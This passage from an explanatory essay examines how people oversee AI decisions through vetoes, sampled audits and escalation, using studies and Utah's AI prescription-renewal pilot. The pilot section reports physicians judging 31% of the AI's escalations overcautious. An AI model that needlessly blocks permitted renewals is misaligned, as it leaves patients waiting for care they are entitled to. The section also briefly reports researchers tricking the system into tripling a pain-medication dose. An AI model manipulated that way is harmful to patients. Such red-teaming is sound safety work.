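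The case for keeping a veto over an AI that is more accurate than its overseer is strongest when the overseer knows a relevant fact that the AI hasn't seen and can use it properly. The overseer then doesn't need to weigh the shared evidence better than the AI does. In another encouraging example, a technical fault made a risk tool for child-welfare hotlines show some wrong scores, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendations when the score was wrong.

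But people too easily believe that they know better than the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. An overseer's advantage may also be temporary. Most of what the bail judges knew came from a written report, usually before they had seen the defendant, and a newer algorithm could read that report too. The algorithm they overruled was a simple points system, and Angelova and colleagues estimate that 95% of the judges would have done worse than a more sophisticated model.

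### Hiring managers and teachers

Hiring managers also tend to overrule good advice. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red (worst), and 445 managers could hire whomever they liked. A manager made an exception by hiring one applicant while passing over another with a better rating. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

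Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% less time in the job. This loss was important for these firms because the median worker who left had stayed only 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. In the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

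Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been hires made after better-rated applicants had turned down offers. They partly addressed this by looking at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant did. Those passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is weaker than the bail study's because nobody assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions.

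*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) reports that letting managers at a car-parts retailer overrule a data-driven tool significantly reduced profits.

People can also fail by leaving an error uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out that the grade was wrong. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

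When a grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as coming from an AI than if it was labelled as a colleague's. Their own grades were about 1.6 points from the fair grade with the AI label and 1.4 with the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the grade was too generous, the label made no reliable difference.

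So the direction of an error can affect whether a person stops it, and an organisation that checks only one direction may misjudge its overseers. More worryingly, teachers with either label left much of the error in place. A grade left at 5 would have been 3 points off, and the teachers' final grades were on average between 1.4 and 1.9 points off. The theorem allows a person to correct obvious errors, but these teachers often failed to correct one fully even with the answer in front of them. However, they were completing a survey and might take more care with their own students.

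### Ways to limit a veto

The simplest restriction is to require reviewers to give a reason for a veto. They could be required to name either a fact the AI didn't have or a specific mistake that someone else can check, rather than just saying "I disagree". If it's a missing fact, staff can give it to the AI and see whether its answer changes. The requirement would block vetoes based on a different reading of the same evidence, which is where a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI does the most harm. It wouldn't have stopped the judges who relied on missing telephone numbers, so the organisation would also need to learn which reasons predict real errors. The form for recording reasons should be short, so that it doesn't discourage good vetoes.

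Letting reviewers stop a decision but not replace it prevents bad replacements, but the stopped cases create more work. In the invented service, handling 560 stopped cases a day at five minutes each would take about 47 hours, or roughly six people's working days. The organisation has to pay for that time or let the queue grow, and a longer queue makes each needless stop more harmful because the case waits longer.

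Requiring a second reviewer to agree before a veto takes effect sharply reduces false overrides, but it also lets more of the AI's errors through. Suppose the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and judges independently. The pair would catch 35% of 35% of the AI's errors, or about 25 a day, and overturn 5% of 5% of its right answers, also about 25. For yes-or-no answers, accuracy would return to that of the AI alone, a big improvement on the 4.2 points lost with one reviewer. But if the veto is stop-only and an uncaught error does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, one reviewer is better, because requiring a second would let through 45 more errors a day.

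Two colleagues who see the same file will rarely judge it independently, and a supervisor may simply side with the machine. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes US immigration detention after June 2017, when a risk tool was changed so that it no longer recommended release. Officers overruled its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overturn the officers' decisions to release. The second signature therefore made the changed tool harder to overrule. It might be safer to require a second signature for replacing an output but not for pausing one.

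A veto budget, which limits how often a person can intervene, has the best experimental support. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI decided how much of each product to load. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to follow the AI, to change its quantities freely, or to reduce them for at most two products per machine.

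Workers who could override the AI freely cut inventory by 1.95% but also sales by 1.19%. Workers whose overrides were limited cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because they made better choices about which products to override. This is a rare case of people improving on an AI that could act without them. The company didn't retrain anyone or change the algorithm.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how someone should spend such a budget. Their model is based on caseworkers who can depart from a standard rule when they assign homeless households to scarce housing. With τ cases to go and k overrides left, let V(τ, k) be the total benefit the caseworker can expect. They should override now only if the gain is at least

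V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is the value of keeping that override for later.

Suppose an overseer has two outputs left to check and one veto. Half of all outputs are fine. Of the bad ones, nine in ten would cost $10 and one in ten would cost $1,000. Saving the veto for the second output is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $1,000) = $54.50 on average, so the overseer should let a $10 error through on the first. If every bad output cost $100 instead, a saved veto would be worth $50, and the overseer should stop the first error they see. When a few errors do most of the harm, overseers with a limited number of vetoes need to save them for those errors.

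It isn't clear that people with a limited number of overrides will save them for the cases where they help most. In records from St Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers' overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain this. The theoretical model of an override budget also assumes that people know how much each override will gain, and under that assumption a limit can only do harm. In practice, a budget helps because people often misjudge which outputs to stop, and having fewer overrides makes them choose more carefully.

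A fixed budget of vetoes suits vending machines, where missing a third mistake means a few unsold drinks. It would be reckless in a hospital, where an AI that has started to fail might produce ten dangerous orders in an hour. A hospital overseer who uses up the budget should still be able to stop outputs, but someone should then have to investigate whether the overseer or the AI has gone wrong.

### Scoring overseers

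An organisation can also measure each person's vetoes and leave the power with those who use it well. The important measures are how often the vetoes are right and how much harm they prevent. An overseer who is right one time in 20 is doing well if an error does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. The frequency of vetoes isn't a good measure. Hiring managers who made more exceptions did worse, but among the bail judges, frequency and skill were not significantly related.

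Such scores need a lot of data. If half of a person's vetoes are right in the long run, their success rate over 24 vetoes could easily fall anywhere between 30% and 70% by chance. Angelova and colleagues found that judges' skill persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the first and second halves of their cases after allowing for noise. But most of their estimates were too imprecise to identify an individual judge's performance reliably. Outcome data can also be missing, because a successful veto often prevents anyone from finding out what the AI's output would have done.

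*Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* suggests scoring each intervention instead of each person. In its field experiments, the interventions that an algorithm predicted would help added to profits, and the paper recommends blocking those predicted to do harm. That may be sensible for shop prices. In higher-stakes work, it would let a machine decide which human objections count, and a shared flaw could make both the AI and the algorithm screening the objections wrong about the same case.

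Scoring also changes how people behave, and an overseer who could lose the veto after a few mistakes may respond by never using it. Following a recommendation can already protect someone from the blame they would risk by vetoing it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and argues that recommendations change the personal consequences of a decision for the judge. Pressure on judges doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct by defendants.

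### Whether a veto that can be withdrawn is still control

If most people who overrule an AI make its results worse, an organisation has good reason to take that power away from them. In the bail courts, it might even make sense to start with no overrides and grant the power to judges who have shown they can use it. But an overseer whose veto depends on someone else's approval has less control than one whose veto is secure. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight, lists common wrong assumptions, including that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system.

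The answer depends partly on whose control is at stake. A hospital still controls its AI if it takes the veto from one doctor and gives it to a better-qualified colleague. But if it withdraws every doctor's veto because the AI is more accurate than all of them, it gives up this form of control and needs another. It also gives up this control if the score used to choose overseers only measures agreement with the AI, since the only overseers left would be those who never object.

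A person's accuracy on ordinary cases is also weak evidence of how well they would use a veto in an emergency. A doctor who often misjudges routine prescriptions may still be the first to notice that the AI has begun mixing up patients' records. An official may also veto a decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as because it is unlawful or the person affected hasn't had a hearing. It would be a mistake to count that veto as a false override because the AI's prediction later came true.

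It therefore makes sense to separate the power to replace the AI's answer with one's own from the power to pause an output and call for help. Replacing an answer is a way of contributing to the work, so an organisation can reasonably restrict it to people whose contributions help. The power to pause should be much harder to lose. An organisation might withdraw it for bad faith or gross carelessness, but only if another person takes it over at once, and a poor record of second-guessing the AI shouldn't be enough. Keeping this power will lead to some needless pauses, but the organisation can limit the disruption by making each pause short and easy to undo.

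## Auditing a sample instead of reviewing every output

An overseer who holds outputs for review has to judge each one, and someone less accurate than the AI will often judge wrongly. An equally fallible auditor does less damage, because auditors check only a sample of outputs, usually after those outputs have taken effect, to learn how well the system works. If an auditor mistakes a right answer for an error, the estimate of the system's error rate gets slightly worse, but nobody receives a wrong answer as a result.

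Auditing also takes less labour. Skimming all of the hypothetical service's decisions would take 83 hours a day, while an auditor could study 400 of them for five minutes each in 33 hours.

### The steps of an audit

The organisation first decides what counts as an error. A narrow definition, such as "the dose was above the printed maximum", is easy to check but covers few of the ways a prescription can be wrong. A broader one, such as "a competent doctor wouldn't have prescribed this", covers more, but auditors will disagree about when it applies. Some errors do far more harm than others, so auditors should also record how serious each one is.

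Auditors draw cases at random from everything the system handled, because the team that runs the system may pick ones that went well. The sample has to include refusals and abandoned requests, or a service that wrongly turns people away will look better than it is.

The auditor judges each case before seeing the AI's answer, because people who see the answer first tend to accept it. For open-ended work such as a report, the auditor can list what a good answer must contain before reading the AI's version.

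Where the auditor and the AI disagree, a second auditor decides, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. The second auditor should also recheck some cases on which the first auditor and the AI agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. Rechecking only the disagreements can lower the error count but cannot raise it.

If the auditors find 8 errors in 400 cases, their best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 3.9%.

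Before anyone sees the audit result, the organisation should decide what error rate will make it act and what it will do. For example, it might agree to suspend the system if the estimated error rate exceeds 4%. Without a threshold set beforehand, managers who depend on the system can find a reason to accept 5%.

### How many cases to check

Suppose auditors check 250 outputs and find no errors. The system may still make some. If its true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n outputs without meeting an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

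p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) = 1.2%.

In the hypothetical service, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 wrong decisions a day. If auditors find no errors in a sample of n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so they would need about 3,000 error-free cases to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

The number of outputs sampled matters much more than their share of the total. An auditor who checks a random sample of 250 learns almost as much about ten million outputs as about ten thousand. A rule such as "check 5% of outputs" therefore samples too few in a small service and more than necessary in a huge one.

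In acceptance sampling, a factory inspects a fixed number of items from a delivery and accepts the delivery if no more than a set number are faulty. Utah applies a similar rule to an AI from the company Legion that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements. If physicians would disagree with the AI 1% of the time in the long run, it has about an 89% chance of passing. The chance falls to 44% at a 2% disagreement rate and 3% at a 4% rate. The rule is therefore good at stopping a bad system, but whether a system near the limit passes is largely a matter of chance.

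Sequential sampling usually needs fewer cases than a fixed sample, because the auditor updates a score after each case and stops as soon as the answer is clear. Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 6% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the rise. Each error adds ln(0.06/0.02), or 1.10, to the score, and each right output subtracts 0.042. The auditor raises the alarm if the score reaches 2.77 and passes the system if it falls to −1.56. Three errors in the first 15 cases are enough for an alarm, and 38 right outputs in a row are enough for a pass. An auditor who never misjudges an output would need 116 cases with a fixed sample, but only about 70 to 90 on average with this method. The limits have to be designed for repeated checks, because an auditor who keeps rechecking an ordinary fixed-size test and stops when it looks bad will raise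 far too many false alarms.

Auditors can also take extra cases from the groups where errors are most likely or most harmful, as long as they correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose 500 of the service's 10,000 daily decisions are high-risk. A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of them, so the auditors draw 200 high-risk and 200 ordinary cases. They find 20 errors in the first group (10%) and 3 in the second (1.5%). The sample's raw error rate is 5.8%, but high-risk cases make up only 5% of the service's decisions, so the overall estimate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1.5% = 1.9%.

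### When the auditor makes more mistakes than the system

These calculations assume that the auditor is always right. The reviewer in the invented service, working unaided, recognises 70% of the AI's errors and wrongly disagrees with 10% of its right answers. As an auditor, the same person would report an error rate of

0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.2%,

when the truth is 2%. Seven in eight of the reported errors would be right answers. A manager who believed the report might shut down a system that is much more accurate than the person auditing it.

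If the organisation knows how often the auditor errs, it can correct the figure. With e, s and f as in the veto formula, except that s and f now describe the auditor's verdicts, the reported rate is e·s + (1 − e)·f. Solving for e gives

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

Here that is (0.112 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.02, the right answer. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

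The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate noisy. If the AI's error rate triples from 2% to 6%, the auditor's reported rate rises only from 11.2% to 13.6%. To detect that rise 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor has to check about 1,130 cases, which takes about 94 hours at five minutes a case. A perfect auditor would need to check about 116 cases, which takes about ten hours.

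The organisation also has to know s and f, and a small error in f changes the corrected error rate a lot. If f is really 10%, believing it is 9% gives a corrected rate of 3.6%, and believing it is 11% gives 0.3%. Measuring f to within one percentage point would take about 3,500 cases in which the AI's answer is known to be right, and an organisation that could easily get that many might not need this auditor.

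An inaccurate auditor is more useful for noticing a change in the error rate than for measuring the rate. If the auditor's habits stay the same, a lasting rise in reported errors means the AI or its cases have changed. But an auditor who becomes stricter produces the same rise. Planted test cases with known answers can show which has happened.

### Ways to get better judgments

The improvement that takes the least extra work is often a second opinion on the cases the first auditor marks as errors. The table compares arrangements for detecting a rise from 2% to 6%. Every auditor in the table except the perfect one has the same error rates as the reviewer, and when an arrangement uses several auditors, they judge independently.

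| Who judges the sample | Reported errors at a true 2% | Reported errors at a true 6% | Cases needed | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect auditor | 2.0% | 6.0% | 116 | 116 |
| One auditor, before seeing the AI's answer | 11.2% | 13.6% | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| One auditor who sees the AI's answer first and drops half of all objections | 5.6% | 6.8% | 2,420 | 2,420 |
| One auditor, with a second confirming each reported error | 2.0% | 3.9% | 410 | 460 |
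| Majority of three, with the third reading only when two disagree | 4.3% | 7.3% | 340 | 730 |

Seeing the AI's answer first brings the reported rate closer to the truth but makes the audit less informative, because the auditor drops valid objections along with mistaken ones. Adding a second auditor cuts the labour by more than half. Most of the errors the first auditor reports are false alarms, and the second removes nine in ten of these while reading only about one case in nine. The 2.0% in that row is close to the true rate only by coincidence, and the organisation still has to correct the result, because requiring both auditors to object misses about half of the real errors.

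In practice, auditors rarely judge independently, so the savings are smaller. An expert panel helps most when its members have more knowledge or time than an ordinary reviewer, but they may have neither advantage over the best AI systems.

For some tasks, the auditor can compare the AI's output with what later happened. A bank learns whether a borrower repaid, and a hospital may learn from a biopsy whether a scan showed cancer. This evidence doesn't require anyone to be smarter than the AI, but it often arrives late and is incomplete. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the same kind of gap made it hard to count bail judges' mistakes. The bank could approve a small random share of those applicants to find out, which is reasonable for small loans, but doing the same with dangerous drugs would be unacceptable. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, which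 probably explains some of the treatment failures in the Kenyan trial.

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human judgments with many from a machine. A second AI checks every output, and people check a random few of them. Let m be the machine's verdict on a case and h the human one, each equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

error rate = average of m over all cases + average of (h − m) over the cases people checked.

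The first average is cheap and precise but may be biased. The second measures that bias and removes it.

Suppose the checking AI marks 220 of 10,000 outputs as errors, or 2.2%. An expert panel judges a random 500 and finds 10 errors. The checking AI had marked nine of those 10, plus two outputs that were right, so it overcounted by one error in 500, or 0.2 percentage points. Subtracting that from 2.2% gives a combined estimate of 2.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The panel's verdicts alone would have a margin of 1.2 points, and the panel would have to judge about 1,400 cases to match the combined estimate's margin.

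The gain in precision depends on a very good checker. If the checker had marked eight of the 10 errors and seven correct outputs, it would have disagreed with the panel in nine cases, almost as many as there were errors, and the combined estimate would have been no more precise than the panel's own. A refined version of the method recovers part of the gain by giving a weak checker less weight. Both the panel's estimate and the combined one also depend on the human verdicts being correct. If the reviewer from the invented service replaced the panel, the method would estimate the wrong number, 11.2%, more precisely.

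### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions under a plan that moves in stages from reviewing every renewal to auditing a sample. A patient proves their identity, photographs an old label or pill bottle, answers questions about symptoms and other drugs, and pays $4. The AI can renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's AI office can temporarily waive rules to test a new technology.

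Utah's signed contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases.

| Phase | Which renewals physicians check | When they check |
|---|---|---|
| One | All of them, for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | All of them, for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

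In the first phase, a physician must approve the AI's outputs before they take effect, and in the two later phases, a physician audits them. In all three phases, the AI must escalate cases that are complex, contradictory or outside the guidelines, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician.

Published accounts disagree about whether the figure of 250 applies to each class of drug or to all drugs together. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, and Nolan's *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (2026) report 250 for each class. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) repeated that in November. The contract counts the first 250 patients across all drugs. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives 250 patients. The company may have promised more in public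 than the contract requires, or the state may have tightened the terms later, since its AI office can amend the plan in writing.

The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, including blood thinners, so a count by class would mean more than 2,000 reviews before release. If 250 patients with one renewal each were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would get about 28. Even if all 28 renewals in a class were free of errors, the error rate in that class could still be as high as 10%.

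### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Out of every 100 cases, physicians wanted more information on six or seven recommended renewals and judged about nine escalations overcautious.

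Doctronic quotes a higher figure, 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and for 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This kind of one-way recheck can only reduce the error count. The figure would be much more convincing if the second physician had also reviewed some of the renewals the first had approved.

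In an earlier company study of 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. None of those visits tested the renewal service, so the 91% is the best of these figures for judging the pilot.

Even that figure is weak evidence of how often the AI is wrong. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they presumably knew that the AI had recommended each renewal. Nobody has published how often they miss an error or object to a sound renewal. If the AI never erred, reviewers who wrongly objected to 10% of its recommendations would still object to about as many renewals as these physicians did. Reviewers who approved nearly everything would also produce high agreement, whatever the AI's quality. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers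 agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This counts in the AI's favour because it suggests that the system behaves much like another physician, but physicians who often disagree with each other can't measure a small error rate.

The same problem affects Legion's pass mark of 98% agreement. Reviewers who wrongly objected to one right decision in ten would fail a perfect AI almost every time. Reviewers who agreed with everything would pass even a terrible AI, so a company that has to meet the mark has a reason to prefer reviewers who tend to agree. Doctronic's contract lists agreement among its measures but sets no pass mark, and neither 91% nor 97% would have met Legion's.

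Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told the Associated Press that the system had been overly cautious (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but the tuned system would approve some renewals that the old one would have sent to a physician. The first 250 reviews provide the least evidence about those cases, so auditors should sample them heavily after any such change.

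### The licensing board's objection

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. A blood thinner, for example, becomes dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians also opposed letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time.

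The state refused to halt the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. This answers the demand for an immediate halt but not the objection to the later phases, when the patient may already be taking the drug before a physician reviews the renewal.

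The board's strongest point, about what the AI can see, also applies to auditors. Doctronic checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, but not necessarily the patient's medical notes or test results. In the first results, physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a failing kidney, the AI and the auditor can both approve the renewal, and the audit will record agreement. To find such errors, auditors would need the full medical record for at least some of the sample.

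The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly conceded this in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It acknowledged that missing records matter most for long-term illnesses, the pilot's main focus. But it noted that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record, as when a covering doctor works through a queue of requests, and that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their records. The office defended this partly by saying that the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory tests. That is hard to accept, because the list included levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose depends on blood tests, and the memo proposed tests for patients on some blood thinners and a diuretic.

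In response to the objections, the state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot and asked for extra screening questions before each renewal of a blood thinner. It also started an independent review, which was not in the original plan.

### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, and Nonalgorithmic's account of 19 November mentions no move to phase two. The contract's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. The state has presumably granted the one extension the contract allows, of up to a year, since Nonalgorithmic describes the service as still open. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Utah had added other medical AI pilots.

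Nonalgorithmic relays company data, obtained by journalists, that show 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter, compared with 72% in the first results, so the two figures probably count different things. The 2,317 may include people who gave up or whom the system turned away because it couldn't verify their prescription. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up at least 2% of them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's figures on the state's behalf.

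At this volume, the 10% sample in phase three would also be too small. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is fewer than 67 a month, so the sample would contain six or seven cases a month. Even if seven cases contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 35%. Doctronic expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year, and 10% would be plenty at that volume. The state could fix this by requiring a minimum sample, such as 250 cases a month, or every renewal if there are fewer.

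### Harm already done and disasters not drawn

An audit after the fact can't undo errors already made, though it can prevent more. Suppose the invented service's error rate jumps from 2% to 6%, which adds 400 wrong decisions a day. A perfect auditor who checked 116 cases a day would probably notice within a day. An auditor with the reviewer's accuracy, checking as many cases, would need about ten days, and by then the service would have made about 4,000 extra wrong decisions. Speed matters most where someone can still reverse the decision. A physician who reads a faulty prescription renewal the next morning may reach the patient after one pill, but a monthly sample may come too late.

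Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare disasters. If a fatal error happens once in 100,000 decisions, the invented service would make one about every ten days. Auditors who sample 400 decisions a day see 4% of the total, so they would wait 250 days on average to draw one of these errors, and would still have to recognise it. About 24 others would have happened in the meantime. In practice the organisation would first hear about the deaths from relatives or the police, so it needs a way to receive complaints and trace each one to a decision.

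Some failures appear only when a user provokes them. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), security researchers tricked the system behind Doctronic's renewal service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. In response, the state's status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, states that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and block controlled substances. Even if so, no sample of typical users' requests would have revealed the flaw, which the researchers found by trying to make the system fail.

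When an organisation already knows which cases could end in disaster, it can send them to a human reviewer without waiting for a random sample to pick them. For example, Utah's AI office proposed that if a patient on a blood thinner reports unusual bruising, the system should send the renewal request to a physician before renewing any prescription.

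## Escalation: choosing which cases reach a person

In escalation, the AI decides most cases, and a selected few go to a person or a stronger process. One example is a rule that sends every blood-thinner patient with unusual bruising to a physician. If the invented service escalates 500 of its 10,000 daily cases, reviewers can spend five minutes on each and finish in 42 working hours, half the time they would need to skim everything. But the reviewers now decide those cases, so they can also make the results worse. The organisation has to pick cases on which a person will do better than the AI, and these aren't always the cases that are hard for the AI.

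### A hard case may be harder still for the person

Suppose the service handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates the 500 its AI is least sure about. The AI would get 80% of these right, and its 100 errors would be half of its daily total. A reviewer who gets 90% right makes only 50 errors, which raises the service's overall accuracy from 98% to 98.5%. A reviewer who gets 70% right makes 150 errors, which lowers overall accuracy to 97.5%.

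This condition is easy to miss because sending a hard case to a person sounds cautious, but a blurred scan is harder for a person to read too. The reviewer in the invented service is right in 89.6% of all cases. A manager who assumed the same accuracy on escalated cases would expect a gain of almost half a point, but the reviewer's accuracy may well fall below 80% when the evidence is thin or contradictory.

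A case that is hard for the AI may be easy for a person who has information the AI lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI that each draw on part of the same pool of information. How much those parts overlap helps determine whether the person, the AI or the pair should decide. An organisation can also test this directly by recording the AI's answer to every escalated case before the reviewer decides, and later comparing both answers with the truth.

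### Confidence thresholds

The simplest trigger is low confidence, where the AI refers a case if its probability of being right falls below a set level. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best level decades ago for machines that read printed characters. Let p be the machine's probability of being right, L the cost of a wrong answer and d the cost of referring the case. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so the machine should refer the case when

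p < 1 − d/L.

If an error costs $100 and a referral costs $5, the machine should refer anything below 95%.

Chow's rule gives every referral the same cost, which leaves out the person's own mistakes. If the person is right with probability q, a referral really costs d + (1 − q)L, and the machine should refer the case only when

p < q − d/L.

If the reviewer is right 90% of the time on such cases, the threshold drops from 95% to 85%. The organisation would pay for referrals between those two levels without reducing its total costs.

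A threshold works only if the AI's stated probabilities match how often it is right. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues took the raw probability that GPT-4o gave to the word "true" when asked about each statement. They sorted the statements into 200 groups by this probability, then replaced each probability with the share of statements in the group that were actually true.

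They then had 1,501 people judge statements with GPT-4o's corrected probability on screen. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o was confident, people did worse than if they had copied it. The researchers therefore let GPT-4o decide whenever its probability that a statement was true was below 33% or above 69%. They tested this and other arrangements on new participants.

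| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who didn't see its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

Escalation beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, but people had to judge nearly half of the statements. Escalation helps less when the AI is more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, got 86.4% right with web search, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that sending people the 13.9% of its cases best suited to escalation would add about 0.4 points.

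Even that may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes that people would do as well on the statements where Sol has low confidence as they did on those where GPT-4o had equally low confidence. The statements that still leave a stronger model with low confidence are probably harder. The answer key was also wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked.

### Dividing X-rays between radiologists and AI

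In their chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues used an AI that was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists. They calculated whether each case should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, pricing radiologists' time at $10 a case.

How many cases should reach a radiologist depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis does. If missing a cloudy area in the lung costs less than $100, the AI should read almost everything. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in up to about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases between radiologists and the AI would save about $5 of reading time per case compared with radiologists reading everything unaided, and its mistakes would cost less. No hospital has tested this division on its patients, and the calculation considers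 only one finding at a time.

Radiologists should work unaided on most of their cases because the AI's predictions made their assessments worse when the AI was uncertain. A confidence threshold escalates exactly these uncertain cases. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding the AI's probability made results only 0.2 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance. An organisation that escalates uncertain cases therefore has little reason to show reviewers the AI's answer first.

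### Predicting who will do better

Confidence thresholds select cases based only on how confident the AI is. Learned deferral, which Mozannar and Sontag developed in an influential 2020 paper, also accounts for how likely the person is to be right. Developers collect past cases with the AI's answer, the person's answer and the truth, and train a model to predict which of the two will be right. The system then refers a new case only if the person's predicted advantage is large enough to justify involving them.

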